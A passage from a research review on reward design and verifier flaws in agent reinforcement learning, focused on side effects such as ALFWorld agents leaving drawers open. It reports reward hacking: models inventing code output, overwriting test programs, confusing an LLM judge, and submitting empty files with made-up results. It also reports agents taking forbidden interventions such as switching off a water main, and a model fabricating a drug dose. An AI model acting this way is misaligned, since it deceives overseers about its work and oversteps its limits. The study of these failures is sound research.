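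The paper interprets this as a sign that the exploration problem is hard to fix. An incomplete reward would explain the result at least as well, especially since the agents given the exploration prompt did explore more at first and then settled on the shortcut.

Island Navigation, another of the four training games, is a better example of failed exploration. The agent should reach a goal without stepping into water, and the hidden score is the same as the visible reward. Models with up to seven billion parameters learned to walk into the water, because this ended the game and avoided the penalty for further steps. Reaching the goal would have earned far more, but the agents didn't find this strategy except in one of the three 14-billion-parameter runs.

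A more direct test would start training from a model that already completes laps and avoids the penalized tile. If early habits determine the outcome, the model should keep doing both. If the visible reward determines it, the model should keep avoiding the tile only when the supervisor is present.

The prompts described neither the goal nor the rewards, partly so that models would not recognize a famous test. Some of the behavior that looks like disregard for the designers' wishes may therefore come from not knowing them. When Çağatan and Zhao told an untrained Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22.

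### Duplicate payments and extra form fields

A verifier is a program that decides whether a run passes, such as ALFWorld's goal check. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested whether the verifiers of two other benchmarks detect changes that nobody requested. AppWorld is the set of simulated applications in which Ma and colleagues trained their agents. In WorkArena, agents use ServiceNow's business software in a web browser to fill in forms and order items.

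Abrich edited correct solutions by hand and ran the edited versions. A separate check of the saved data confirmed what each edit had changed. A false positive is a run with a wrong outcome that the verifier passes.

In one AppWorld task, the agent has to request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct solution sends three requests, and Abrich's version sends the last one twice. The verifier passes it because it matches requests to expected payments by recipient and treats two requests to one person as a single entry. It also passes runs that add the same song to a music queue twice. Each of these two templates has three variants, which gives six false positives.

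| Planted error | AppWorld false positives | WorkArena false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | 0 of 168 | 0 of 93 |
| Unrequested change | 6 of 48 | 36 of 36 |

Another 42 AppWorld runs repeated an action, and 33 of them passed without the repeat adding a new record, as when an agent liked the same song twice. Nine WorkArena runs that skipped a field also passed, but only because the field already had the right value.

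The sharp contrast between the rows doesn't show how common such errors are. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so they partly reflect where a loophole seemed likely. The 36 WorkArena runs also cover only 12 fields in two kinds of form.

WorkArena checks for extra changes with a script in the web page that sets a flag when an unrelated field changes, but submitting the form loads a new page and usually erases the flag. Checking after every field helps, but all eight runs in which the last field filled was an extra text or reference field (one that links to another record) still earned full reward. When Abrich stored the flag outside the page, the verifier rejected all 12 edited runs and passed all 12 correct ones.

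The AppWorld repair was even simpler. Abrich added a check that each coworker who owed money got exactly one new request, and another that the queue grew by exactly the requested number of songs. The repaired verifiers rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs, as well as the 13 earlier agent runs that the original verifiers had passed. In one of those 13 runs, the agent had started playing music without being asked, so the new checks catch duplicates but not every unrequested change.

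### What the audit implies for training

Abrich trained no agents and based the conclusions about reward on the published formulas of three training methods, including Ma and colleagues' ProCredit. All three compute the reward from the verifier's results, so a run that sends a duplicate payment request gets the same reward as a correct run. Abrich calls the reward "indifferent" to the duplicate, meaning that it would neither correct nor encourage sending two requests.

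In 29 of 249 published AppWorld runs that created a payment request, the agent made the same call twice, and six of these runs left two identical requests in the database. All 29 runs failed their task, so none of the 89 passes was undeserved because of a duplicate request.

Abrich proposes training one agent with the original AppWorld tests and another with the repaired ones, using the same amount of computing for each, and counting duplicate writes throughout. The loophole would be harmful if duplicates became more common only with the original tests, but would hardly matter in practice if they stayed equally rare with both. The payment template accounts for only three of the 90 training tasks, so researchers might need many extra runs of those three to see a difference.

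### Random and systematic errors

A verifier's errors are random if they occur by chance, whatever the agent did, and systematic if they depend on what the agent did. An agent can learn to cause or avoid systematic errors. If reaching the goal but leaving a mess should count as a failure, ALFWorld's goal check makes a systematic error, because it counts every such episode as a success.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze random errors. Their theory depends on

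$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR},$$

where TPR is the share of correct attempts that the verifier passes and FPR is the share of incorrect attempts that it passes. If $J$ is positive, training with GRPO should eventually reach the same result as with a perfect verifier, only more slowly. If $J$ is negative, training should make the model worse. They tested this by training a three-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and flipping some verdicts at random. It solved about 12.8% of test problems before training.

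| Incorrect attempts passed | Correct attempts rejected | $J$ | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of $J$ clearly matters, but it is less certain whether the noisy runs would have caught up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that the accuracy gap persisted even with much more compute, in experiments with smaller models on school mathematics.

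Applying this theory to drawers would be misleading. Suppose that of eight attempts at a household game, one succeeds and leaves the searched drawers closed, five succeed but leave one open, and two fail. If only the tidy success should count, the goal check passes the one correct attempt and five of the seven incorrect ones. This gives $J = 1 - 5/7 = 0.29$, almost the same as in the fourth row of the table, where training still helped a little. The theory therefore implies that tidy successes should eventually predominate.

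But GRPO gives all six successes the same advantage, so training doesn't favor the tidy one. The theory assumes that every incorrect attempt is equally likely to pass, whereas the goal check passes every untidy success and no failures. Rad and colleagues' analysis of equally rewarded behaviors would apply better. Like Sinha and colleagues' model, it predicts that the more common behavior takes over, which here would be untidiness.

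### When systematic errors stall or ruin training

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied systematic verifier errors. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimal numbers. With a correct verifier, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 90%. They then built specific errors into the verifier and kept measuring the true accuracy.

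| Verifier's mistake | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flips some verdicts at random | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

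Wrongly rejecting correct answers did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid whatever caused the rejections. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. The other kept using English but added repetitive words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

Wrongly accepting answers was worse. When near misses were accepted, almost every attempt earned the reward by about step 50, which left little to learn from. "Certainly" and "python" had different effects because of the behavior that came with each word. Models that learned to begin with "Certainly" mostly went on to solve the problem properly, while those that learned to write "python" produced code and made up its output.

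Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage,

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of attempts containing pattern $t$ and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that a correct verifier would give attempt $y$. For instance, suppose two of four attempts are correct, so that correct attempts have an advantage of +1 and incorrect ones −1. If a word appears in one correct and two incorrect attempts, its conditional advantage is −1/3. Common patterns with negative values tended to ruin training, while those with positive values usually only stalled it. Rare patterns with negative values tended to disappear.

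The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the final results. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produced fewer errors at first than accepting them on both sides, but led to worse results. Using a correct verifier once every ten steps mostly repaired the stalled runs, while the "python" run needed one every second step to avoid collapse. Even then, the models usually kept the pattern and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

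These errors are artificial, and agents find natural ones in some experiments but not in others. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes one in which models could overwrite the program that tested their code. Only two of eight models learned to do so. When six models were first trained on examples, 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating, two began cheating within 100 steps and their true performance collapsed.

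*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents in changing environments, reports that an agent learned during training to put increasingly complex code into its messages, which confused the language-model judge into passing bad runs. An extra check of the messages' style stopped this. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, describes natural errors in the tests that supply rewards for programming tasks. These errors are also systematic, because a wrong program that passes the tests once will pass them every time.

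*Dose–response of verifier flaws in synthetic agentic RL environments*, an anonymous 2026 submission, found that making half of the training verifiers too lenient lowered the agents' true capability by 7 points, according to Abrich.

### Higher reward without more information-seeking

An agent can also neglect something that would help it earn the reward. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents that had to ask questions before giving an answer, and rewarded only the outcome. In one task, adapted from the medical benchmark MediQ, the agent questions a simulated patient and then chooses among several answers. The reward rose during training, but the number of new clinical facts each question brought out did not, and it sometimes fell.

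They then replaced all of the patient's replies with "Unknown".

| Agent | Score with real replies | Score with "Unknown" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 |
| After training | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 |

The trained agent did better with no information from the patient than the untrained agent did with all of it. It had become better at guessing from the opening description and stuck to its first judgment more often.

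Zou and colleagues attribute this to two weaknesses that reinforce each other. An agent that uses replies poorly gets little reward for asking a good question, so training barely encourages good questions. The agent then receives few informative replies and gets little practice using them. As evidence, they passed the same questions and replies to a stronger inference method, and good questions were then much more closely related to reward. Giving more credit to steps that obtained or used new information raised final performance by up to 60 points across nine tasks.

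### Which results carry over to ALFWorld

Abrich's point about indifference applies most directly here, because it depends only on how the reward works. The two cases differ under a discount, which would tend to discourage sending duplicates, because that takes an extra action, and encourage leaving drawers open, because that saves one.

Boat Race is comparable to ALFWorld without time pressure. Its visible reward seems to favor neither behavior, and the trained agents settled on the simpler one. Leaving a drawer open is simpler than closing it, so a similar outcome is plausible in ALFWorld. Absent Supervisor is closer to ALFWorld with a discount, since good behavior there takes extra steps that only lower the visible reward. However, the size of the gaps in these games doesn't indicate how many drawers an agent would leave open, and ALFWorld, unlike these games, gives the agent a description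 of its task.

Training on ALFWorld can also stall, much as it did in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. Once nearly every attempt succeeds, a pure success reward provides almost no further signal, and tidiness stays at whatever level it has reached. The collapse to near zero in their experiments is much less likely in ALFWorld. Writing "python" earned their model the reward without solving the problem, but leaving a drawer open earns nothing unless the agent also completes the task. For the same reason, their 7-point loss of capability is a poor forecast for ALFWorld, where the goal check is lenient about the rest of the room but still requires the agent to complete the task.

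The results on random errors hardly apply to ALFWorld, because its goal check always returns the same output for the same state. Agents also don't need to discover a loophole the way agents did in *Gaia2*. The ALFWorld agents whose commands researchers have counted almost never close anything and still earn the full reward.

Information self-locking applies only partly to ALFWorld. An agent there can't replace searching with guessing, because it has to find a mug before it can heat it. It could still neglect to check the state of the room, and the reward gives it even less incentive to check than Zou and colleagues' agents had for questioning their patients.

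None of these studies measured an agent's side effects before and after training. Abrich's proposed comparison would be easier to run in ALFWorld than in AppWorld, because open drawers are much more common than duplicate payments. Researchers could train one agent with the usual goal and another with a goal that also requires searched drawers to be closed, then compare both with the original model.

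## Whether neglect of side effects carries over to new settings

If training on the usual goal made agents leave more drawers open in ALFWorld, that would show only a habit in one text game. To count as a disposition, the neglect would also have to appear in settings with different commands, observations and tasks. It would have to exceed the original model's neglect in those settings, since otherwise the training did not cause it. Ignoring a side effect counts as neglect only if the agent had some way of knowing that the user would mind.

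Three readings fit what researchers have seen in ALFWorld so far:

- The original model's care survives. Training teaches the agent to find and heat mugs but leaves its other habits alone. Outside ALFWorld, the trained agent should be about as careful as the original model, however careful that was.
- The agent learns neglect, but only for the training format. It closes fewer drawers than the original model when it sees ALFWorld's prompts and commands, and behaves like the original model elsewhere.
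- The neglect generalizes. The agent learns something broader, such as that only the stated goal matters, and becomes less careful even in settings that have little in common with ALFWorld.

### How much carries over from ALFWorld

Two studies trained models on ALFWorld and tested them in other environments. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model already trained to imitate examples from ALFWorld, the shopping site WebShop and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. The table shows success rates before and after reinforcement learning on ALFWorld.

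| Test environment | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after | Llama 8B, before | Llama 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 26.6% | 92.0% | 21.9% | 82.5% |
| WebShop | 28.6% | 34.3% | 38.3% | 30.5% |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | 31.2% | 29.6% | – | – |
| TextCraft (crafting items) | 33.6% | 36.1% | – | – |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 67.0% | 72.9% | – | – |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | – | – | 14.1% | 9.8% |
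| SciWorld | – | – | 18.0% | 10.0% |

The Qwen model gained 65 points in ALFWorld and an average of 3 elsewhere. The Llama model got worse in all three other environments, even in SciWorld, whose tasks are the most similar to household chores. (The paper's tables give different WebShop figures, but both show a fall.) The Llama model may have had more skill to lose, since it had already been trained on two of the three. Of the four environments that *Paying Less Generalization Tax* used for training from this starting point, ALFWorld preserved performance elsewhere the least.

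The reward trained skills heavily and encouraged neglect weakly or not at all, so if the skills hardly transfer, it would be a little surprising for neglect to transfer strongly. But a simple tendency could transfer more easily than a skill, because it doesn't depend on knowing how a particular environment works.

Xi and colleagues describe one habit that apparently did carry over to a new setting. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and they argue that the seven-billion-parameter agent came to depend on the list. After training on BabyAI, its success rate in WebShop, which provides no such list, fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. But the three-billion-parameter agent improved in WebShop after the same training, from 15.3% to 28.4%, so dependence on the list can't be a general effect of training on BabyAI.

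They also used a language model to sort the trained agents' failures into eight types. "Confirmation bias", which includes neglecting to verify things, made up more than 10% of failures in every setting, and they take this as a sign that training makes agents overconfident. The evidence is weak because an even split among eight types would give each 12.5%, and because they don't report the same breakdown for the untrained models.

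Both studies measured success but not side effects. They do show a problem with measuring side effects in a new environment. An agent that has lost some of its competence may leave a mess because it can't finish the job, and it would look neglectful even if it hasn't learned to neglect side effects.

One remedy for poor transfer might worsen neglect of side effects. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* added irrelevant details to ALFWorld's observations during training, such as a monitor showing a shopping page, and raised the Llama model's later success rate in SciWorld from 10.0% to 12.5%. The paper attributes the gain to the agent learning to pick out what matters for the task and ignore the rest. An agent that ignores everything irrelevant to its goal would also ignore most of the side effects a considerate guest would notice, but nobody has tested whether this training has that effect.

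### Whether the original model's care survives

Reinforcement learning generally changes a model less than imitation does. According to *RL's Razor* (2025), training a model on its own attempts shifts its output probabilities less for the same performance on a new task, and the size of the shift predicts how much the model forgets. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the advantage to training on the model's own attempts. Both results make it more likely that a habit such as closing drawers would survive reinforcement learning, but the model may still forget some of what it learned, and such a habit may not behave like the abilities these studies tested.

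*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) directly tests whether careful behavior survives later training for helpfulness. It uses ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the agent's safety and helpfulness separately from 0 to 3. Most of the requests are legitimate but easy to carry out dangerously, such as freeing up disk space without deleting anything important. Plaut trained four models first for safety and then for helpfulness, and removed every mention of safety from the helpfulness scoring. The second stage therefore resembles training on a success reward that omits side effects.

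The measure of survival is

$$\text{Persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}},$$

where each $S$ is the safety score after that training. It is 1 if helpfulness training did no damage and 0 if it erased everything the safety training had added. The average was 0.84, and for individual models it ranged from 0.64 to 1.05.

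This supports the survival reading, but Plaut used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer the better of two recorded attempts, so the agents did not learn by trial and error. Plaut also could not rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak to change much.

Before training, all 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested showed little care, usually acting at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Qwen 2.5 7B, which many of the ALFWorld papers use, scored 1.47 out of 3 for safety. When a user asked it to give a patient "a larger dosage" of a diabetes drug, it made up a new dose and entered it in the records. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose. If this model also leaves drawers open before ALFWorld training, the same behavior afterward might be mistaken for learned neglect.

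Safety training can also limit what reinforcement learning teaches. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used GRPO to train chatbots on simulated user satisfaction. Some of the users wanted encouragement for harmful habits. In a life-coaching task, two seven-billion-parameter models without safety training learned to give that encouragement, while safety-trained models of the same size mostly did not. Their explanation is that GRPO can only reinforce what a model already produces, and a safety-trained model rarely produces the harmful advice.

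That protection probably doesn't extend to open drawers. A model can avoid encouraging someone to drink, but it leaves a drawer open whenever it moves on without closing it. From the first training update, many episodes achieve the goal but leave things untidy.

The protection was not reliable even for harmful advice. Across 11 models, larger ones learned less harmful behavior in the life-coaching task (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size) but more in a similar task with a general-purpose chatbot (+0.81). The models' initial behavior also did not predict which ones were at risk. Three Qwen1.5 models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all started with no measured tendency to exploit vulnerable users, but the 4-billion-parameter model ended up worse than models half its size or less.

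### Caution that attaches to tool names

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) taught small models to avoid side effects in one setting and then moved them to another. They trained Qwen3-4B to imitate correct solutions in a simulated office, where the agent must ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible, such as deleting an event or sending an email. Before training, the model made 94 irreversible calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks and changed unrelated records in 10% of the tasks. After training, it made no irreversible calls without confirmation and solved more than 99% of the tasks. Changing an unrelated record fails a task, so this happened in fewer than 1% of them.

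They then gave the agent tools for an online shop that it had never seen. The instructions still told it to confirm irreversible actions.

| Agent | Unconfirmed irreversible calls in 547 shop tasks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7 | 74.4% |
| Trained on office tasks and public examples | 37 | 79.0% |
| Same, with misleading refusals removed from the examples | 24 | 82.6% |
| Same, with some tools renamed and their effects described | 19 | 83.9% |

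Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the confirmation habit depended on the names of the office tools. To weaken this dependence, they renamed the tools in a third of the office examples and stated in each tool's description whether its effects were reversible. This helped only slightly, and the difference between 24 and 19 could be due to chance.

The result partly supports the format-bound reading, since the caution learned in the office mostly did not carry over to the shop. But the trained agents were also less cautious in the shop than the original model, which usually asked before spending money. Their greater readiness to act did carry over, and their success rate rose with it. So a habit of acting may generalize better than a habit of checking first, even though the user had confirmed every irreversible action in the office examples before the agent took it.

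ALFWorld training could have a similar effect, because it also rewards decisive action in a narrow set of tasks. However, Kovalenko and Redchych used imitation, and *RL's Razor* found that imitation tends to change a model more than reinforcement learning does.

### Harmless experience and hazardous requests

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found something similar without training any model. Their agents store notes on completed tasks and retrieve the three most relevant notes for each new task. For the household tests, the agents gathered experience only from harmless chores in SafeAgentBench, a benchmark built on ALFRED's simulator. They then received a separate set of harmful instructions.

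All seven models carried out more of the harmful instructions once they had experience to draw on. GPT-4o's rate rose from 21.2% to 29.0%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 24.5% to 36.4%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the increase to "execution bias", meaning that the notes describe how to get things done but never when to hold back. In web tasks, retrieving more notes made the agents even less safe.

A longer prompt can't explain the effect. In a version where the agents gathered experience as they went, the average rate for five models rose from 23.3% to 29.9%. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of equal length, the average rate was 22.7%.

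Part of the increase comes from greater competence, though. Depending on the model, in 18% to 39% of the household cases where it went from safe to unsafe, the notes had mainly helped it write its plan in the right format. It had been "safe" before because its plan didn't work. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) also reports that written skills for harmless tasks, including expert-written ones, improve performance on those tasks and increase unsafe actions in response to harmful requests.

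These results make it more plausible that neglect of side effects carries over to new settings, because they show that a record of harmless successes can make an agent more willing to act in other situations. But the effect lasts only while the notes are in the prompt, and the household notes came from the same benchmark as the tests. Agreeing to a harmful request also differs from neglecting a side effect of a harmless one, such as leaving a drawer open.

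### Exploiting a grader and neglecting a side effect

Some of the best-known evidence that bad behavior generalizes comes from reward hacking. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat in its coding environments. According to the summary of their work in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), the model could then show broader misalignment, including sabotage and pretending to share its developers' aims. If leaving drawers open were a form of reward hacking, this would be a reason to expect it to carry over to new settings.

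An agent that exploits its grader earns the reward without doing the task. In one of Thaman's examples, an agent that should train and evaluate a statistical model finds that the checker never opens the model file, so it submits an empty file with invented results. By contrast, an agent that leaves a drawer open has still put the mug in the cabinet, as the goal predicate requires.

Training also favors exploits and neglect to different degrees. Suppose two of eight attempts exploit the grader and earn a reward of 1, while two of the six honest attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.5, so GRPO gives each rewarded attempt an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The advantage averages +1 for exploiting attempts and $(2-4)/6 = -0.33$ for honest ones, so the exploit quickly becomes more common. Tidy and untidy attempts that succeed equally often both have an average advantage of zero, as in the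 earlier mug example. Even with a discount, neglect doesn't turn failures into successes the way an exploit does.

The spread of misalignment may also depend partly on whether the model treats the exploit as breaking a rule. Eshuijs and colleagues report that inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, was one of the measures that reduced the spread in MacDiarmid and colleagues' work. ALFWorld's instructions never mention closing drawers, so the agent has little reason to treat leaving one open as cheating. The comparison would be closer if the prompt included an instruction to keep the room tidy but the reward did not depend on it, because the agent could then earn full reward while disobeying an instruction.

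Thaman also compared how often related models exploit graders. DeepSeek-V3 did so in 0.6% of runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%, and the gap appeared in all four types of task. The two share an architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on examples. Because all of the later training differed, the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Two Claude models whose training included reinforcement learning had rates of 0%, rising to 1.2% and 1.8% on harder versions of the tasks, so the kind of reinforcement learning and whatever accompanies it evidently matter a great deal.

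The reward hacking results show that reinforcement learning can produce tendencies that carry over to new settings, but they provide little evidence about whether neglect of side effects learned in ALFWorld would do so. Çağatan and Zhao's gridworld agents are a closer comparison because their reward also omitted something the designers wanted, but the two researchers leave transfer to tool-using agents for later work.

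### Whether current models overlook hazards

ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *HomeLoop* that when current models fail at household tasks, it is often because they do too much rather than because they overlook something. In their simulated house, a robot with access to cameras, sensors and appliances has to respond to events such as a smoke alarm. The alarm may mean that a pan is on fire, that someone is cooking or that the sensor is faulty, and each cause needs a different response. Six models attempted each of 20 tasks twice, for 240 runs in total. A failed run can appear in several columns of the table.

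| Model | Failed runs, out of 40 | Forbidden intervention | Missed required intervention | Object or house in the wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 18 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 | 11 | 0 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 12 | 2 | 15 |
| All | 122 | 42 | 16 | 59 |

Forbidden interventions outnumbered missed ones by more than two to one. Astra, Gemini and Luna switched off the stove or the water main 40 times in response to alarms, 39 of them before looking at any camera images. Gemma was the exception, with no forbidden interventions and eight missed ones.

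These models don't ignore hazards when an alarm draws attention to them. But turning off the water because someone spilled a watering can is a side effect, since nobody asked for it and the residents would mind. This behavior resembles the tendency to act at the first opportunity that Plaut found in smaller models. A test that counted only unfinished tidying would miss this kind of carelessness.

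In the last column, the most common problem was an object or part of the house in the wrong state. The models did worst when no alarm signalled that something needed doing. In 12 attempts, no model locked up the house after the resident left, and only Astra emptied the dryer when it finished. In 102 of the 122 failed runs, the model itself decided to stop. These failures are closer to leaving drawers open, although some were probably due to poor perception or clumsy planning.

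Pressure to economize seems to make such omissions more likely. When ElMallah and colleagues showed Astra the cost of each action, it completed 10 tasks instead of 12. At the dryer, it chose to notify the resident as "the best inexpensive option" and left the laundry inside. They ran each task once and put the cost in the prompt rather than in a training reward, but a discount similarly penalizes every extra step.

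Agents may make a different balance of errors when they create the hazards themselves. ElMallah and colleagues cite IS-Bench, a benchmark of such hazards, on which GPT-4o completed 81.3% of tasks but only 33.8% safely. Their own results come mostly from one house. They also did not train any of the models, so they can't show where the models' behavior came from.

Gemma was restrained in the main house but made 15 forbidden interventions in ten other homes. It switched off the stove while a resident was cooking in seven of the eight homes where ElMallah and colleagues tried that task. Because its restraint varied between homes, researchers who test dispositions in only one new environment could easily mistake such variation for an effect of training.

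### An experiment with two agents

None of these studies trained an agent on a household goal and then counted its side effects in a different setting. An experiment could do this by training two ALFWorld agents that differ only in their reward. Both would start from the same model and train on the same games for the same number of updates, using GiGPO with its usual discount factor of 0.95.

The goal-only agent would earn 10 points when the goal predicate becomes true. The tidy-reward agent would earn 10 points at that moment if every drawer and cabinet it had opened was closed, and 5 if any was still open. Both agents' games would still end at success, which leaves no time to close the receptacle where the object belongs, so the tidy reward would exempt that receptacle.

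The starting model must sometimes close the drawers it searches, because training can't reduce care that the model doesn't already show. If it closes all the drawers it searches in only 1% of attempts, only 8% of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one such attempt, and the tidy-reward agent will rarely have an example to reinforce. The researchers could first have the model imitate a few dozen expert games in which the player closes searched drawers, then use the resulting model, before any reinforcement learning, as the untrained baseline.

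All three models would play unseen ALFWorld games, continue for ten steps after success and work in an unfamiliar environment. A simulated office would be a good choice for the last test, with tasks that leave something to clear up, such as temporary copies of a file or provisional bookings made while looking for a meeting time. The three readings predict different results for the goal-only agent, compared with the untrained model:

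| Reading | ALFWorld | After success | Simulated office |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original care survives | Closes as much | Closes as much | Clears up as much |
| The agent learns neglect only for the training format | Closes less | Probably closes less | Clears up as much |
| The neglect generalizes | Closes less | Closes less | Clears up less |

The tidy-reward agent would help identify the cause. If both trained agents cleared up less than the untrained model in the office, the likely cause would be reinforcement learning on a narrow set of games rather than what the reward omitted. If the goal-only agent alone cleared up less, the omission would be the cause. If the tidy-reward agent closed every drawer in ALFWorld but did no better than the goal-only agent in the office, that would suggest that tidiness, like the confirmation habit in Kovalenko and Redchych, does not carry over from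 the setting where the agent learned it.

Another test could rename ALFWorld's commands and furniture, such as using "shut" for "close", while keeping the same rooms. If an agent became tidier after this change, its neglect would have been tied to the original wording rather than to household chores in general.

The researchers should compare the models on tasks that all of them complete and, for each agent, measure the share of things it opened or created that it then closed or cleaned up. This would keep differences in competence from being mistaken for differences in care.

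The ALFWorld part would take little work. Distinguishing an agent that closes 20% of what it opens from one that closes 30% would take roughly 290 openings per agent, if openings are treated as independent. The GiGPO agent whose commands researchers have counted would reach that number in about 400 games, or somewhat more if the exempt receptacles are left out, so each agent could play the 274 standard test games twice. It would take more work to repeat the training several times with each reward and to test in more than one unfamiliar environment. Gemma's behavior in other people's kitchens suggests that testing in more than one is necessary.

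## Rewards that also score what should stay unchanged

In the proposed experiment, the tidy-reward agent would lose half its reward for leaving any searched drawer open. Designers could also write stricter goals, compare the room with an expected end state, penalize actions that remove later options, cap a penalty counted separately from the reward, or keep scoring the room after success. All of these methods need either a list of what may change or a well-chosen number, and several can make doing nothing the best choice.

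### Extra clauses in the goal predicate

The simplest repair is a stricter goal. For the task of putting a pencil in a drawer, the goal predicate could become

$$\exists o\,\exists r\,\big(\text{pencil}(o)\wedge\text{drawer}(r)\wedge\text{in}(o,r)\big)\;\wedge\;\forall r\,\big(\text{opened}(r,s)\rightarrow\text{opened}(r,s_0)\big),$$

where $s_0$ is the state at the start and $s$ the current state. The second part requires every receptacle that is open now to have been open at the start. The agent has to close what it opened, but not what somebody else left open.

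This would also keep the game going until the agent closed the drawer with the pencil in it, so the destination would need no exemption.

Scoring what should stay unchanged makes rewards much rarer. The GiGPO agent that almost never closed anything would lose nearly every game in which it had to open something, leaving it few successes to learn from. It would probably need to imitate some games in which the player closes what it opens first, or earn partial credit.

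A clause about doors also does not cover a misplaced plate. *SafetyALFRED* (2026), a benchmark that adds hazards to ALFRED's tasks, takes the same approach further. It defines six kinds of hazard, each with a condition on the state and an action that removes it. The agent should work toward its goal only when no hazard is present. Someone has to write the condition and action for every new kind of hazard.

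### Comparison with an expected end state

A broader check compares the whole end state with an expected one and fails the attempt if anything differs. It catches changes that nobody anticipated, but most chores have several acceptable end states. In a kitchen with three mugs and four cabinets, "put a hot mug in a cabinet" has 12 good outcomes, and a comparison with one of them would reject the other 11. The check therefore has to exempt whatever the task may change, including objects that were in the way, like the wine bottle in the sink. The agent can then make a mess of anything exempted without being penalized.

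*When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a checklist of relevant objects instead. Its benchmark, LongAct, has 300 long household tasks with an average of nine goals each. Annotators specify where each relevant object should end up and what state it should be in, including whether doors are open and switches are on. The agent ends its own attempt with a Stop action, so it has time to close things. GPT-5, working inside the paper's planning system, got 59% of the objects right but completed only 16% of the tasks. Humans got 93% of the objects right.

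LongAct is an evaluation, and using it as a reward could give an agent credit for doing nothing. Full success is rare, so a designer might reward the share of objects in the right state. If nine of a checklist's 12 objects have to change and three should stay as they are, an agent that does nothing scores 25%. Subtracting the untouched room's score would remove this credit, and an agent that only disturbed the three objects would then score below zero.

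A check can also cover whether the agent changed only what it had permission to change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) scores the goal and the permissions separately on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Across 11 models, the agent made an unauthorized change in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal.

### A penalty for each open receptacle

Suppose success earns 10 points and the agent loses $c$ points for each receptacle it leaves open, with both amounts due at the end and a discount factor of 0.95. The agent has opened a drawer and found only a candle. Closing the drawer now delays the reward by one step. If the agent walks away and changes its mind later, it has to go back, close the drawer and return to where it was, which takes three steps. Closing pays if

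$$10 \times 0.95 > 10 - c \quad\text{or}\quad 10 \times 0.95^3 > 10 - c,$$

so $c$ must exceed 0.5 in the first case and about 1.43 in the second. (The discount for the rest of the task applies to both sides and cancels out.)

| Penalty | Leave it open | Close it now | Come back later | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.70 | 9.50 | 8.57 | Leave it open |
| 1.0 | 9.00 | 9.50 | 8.57 | Close it now, but don't come back for it |
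| 2.0 | 8.00 | 9.50 | 8.57 | Close it now, or come back if necessary |

With a discount factor of 1, any positive penalty is enough if the agent has steps to spare. Because the penalty depends on the end state, the agent can't gain by repeatedly opening and closing the same drawer, as it could if each closing earned a bonus.

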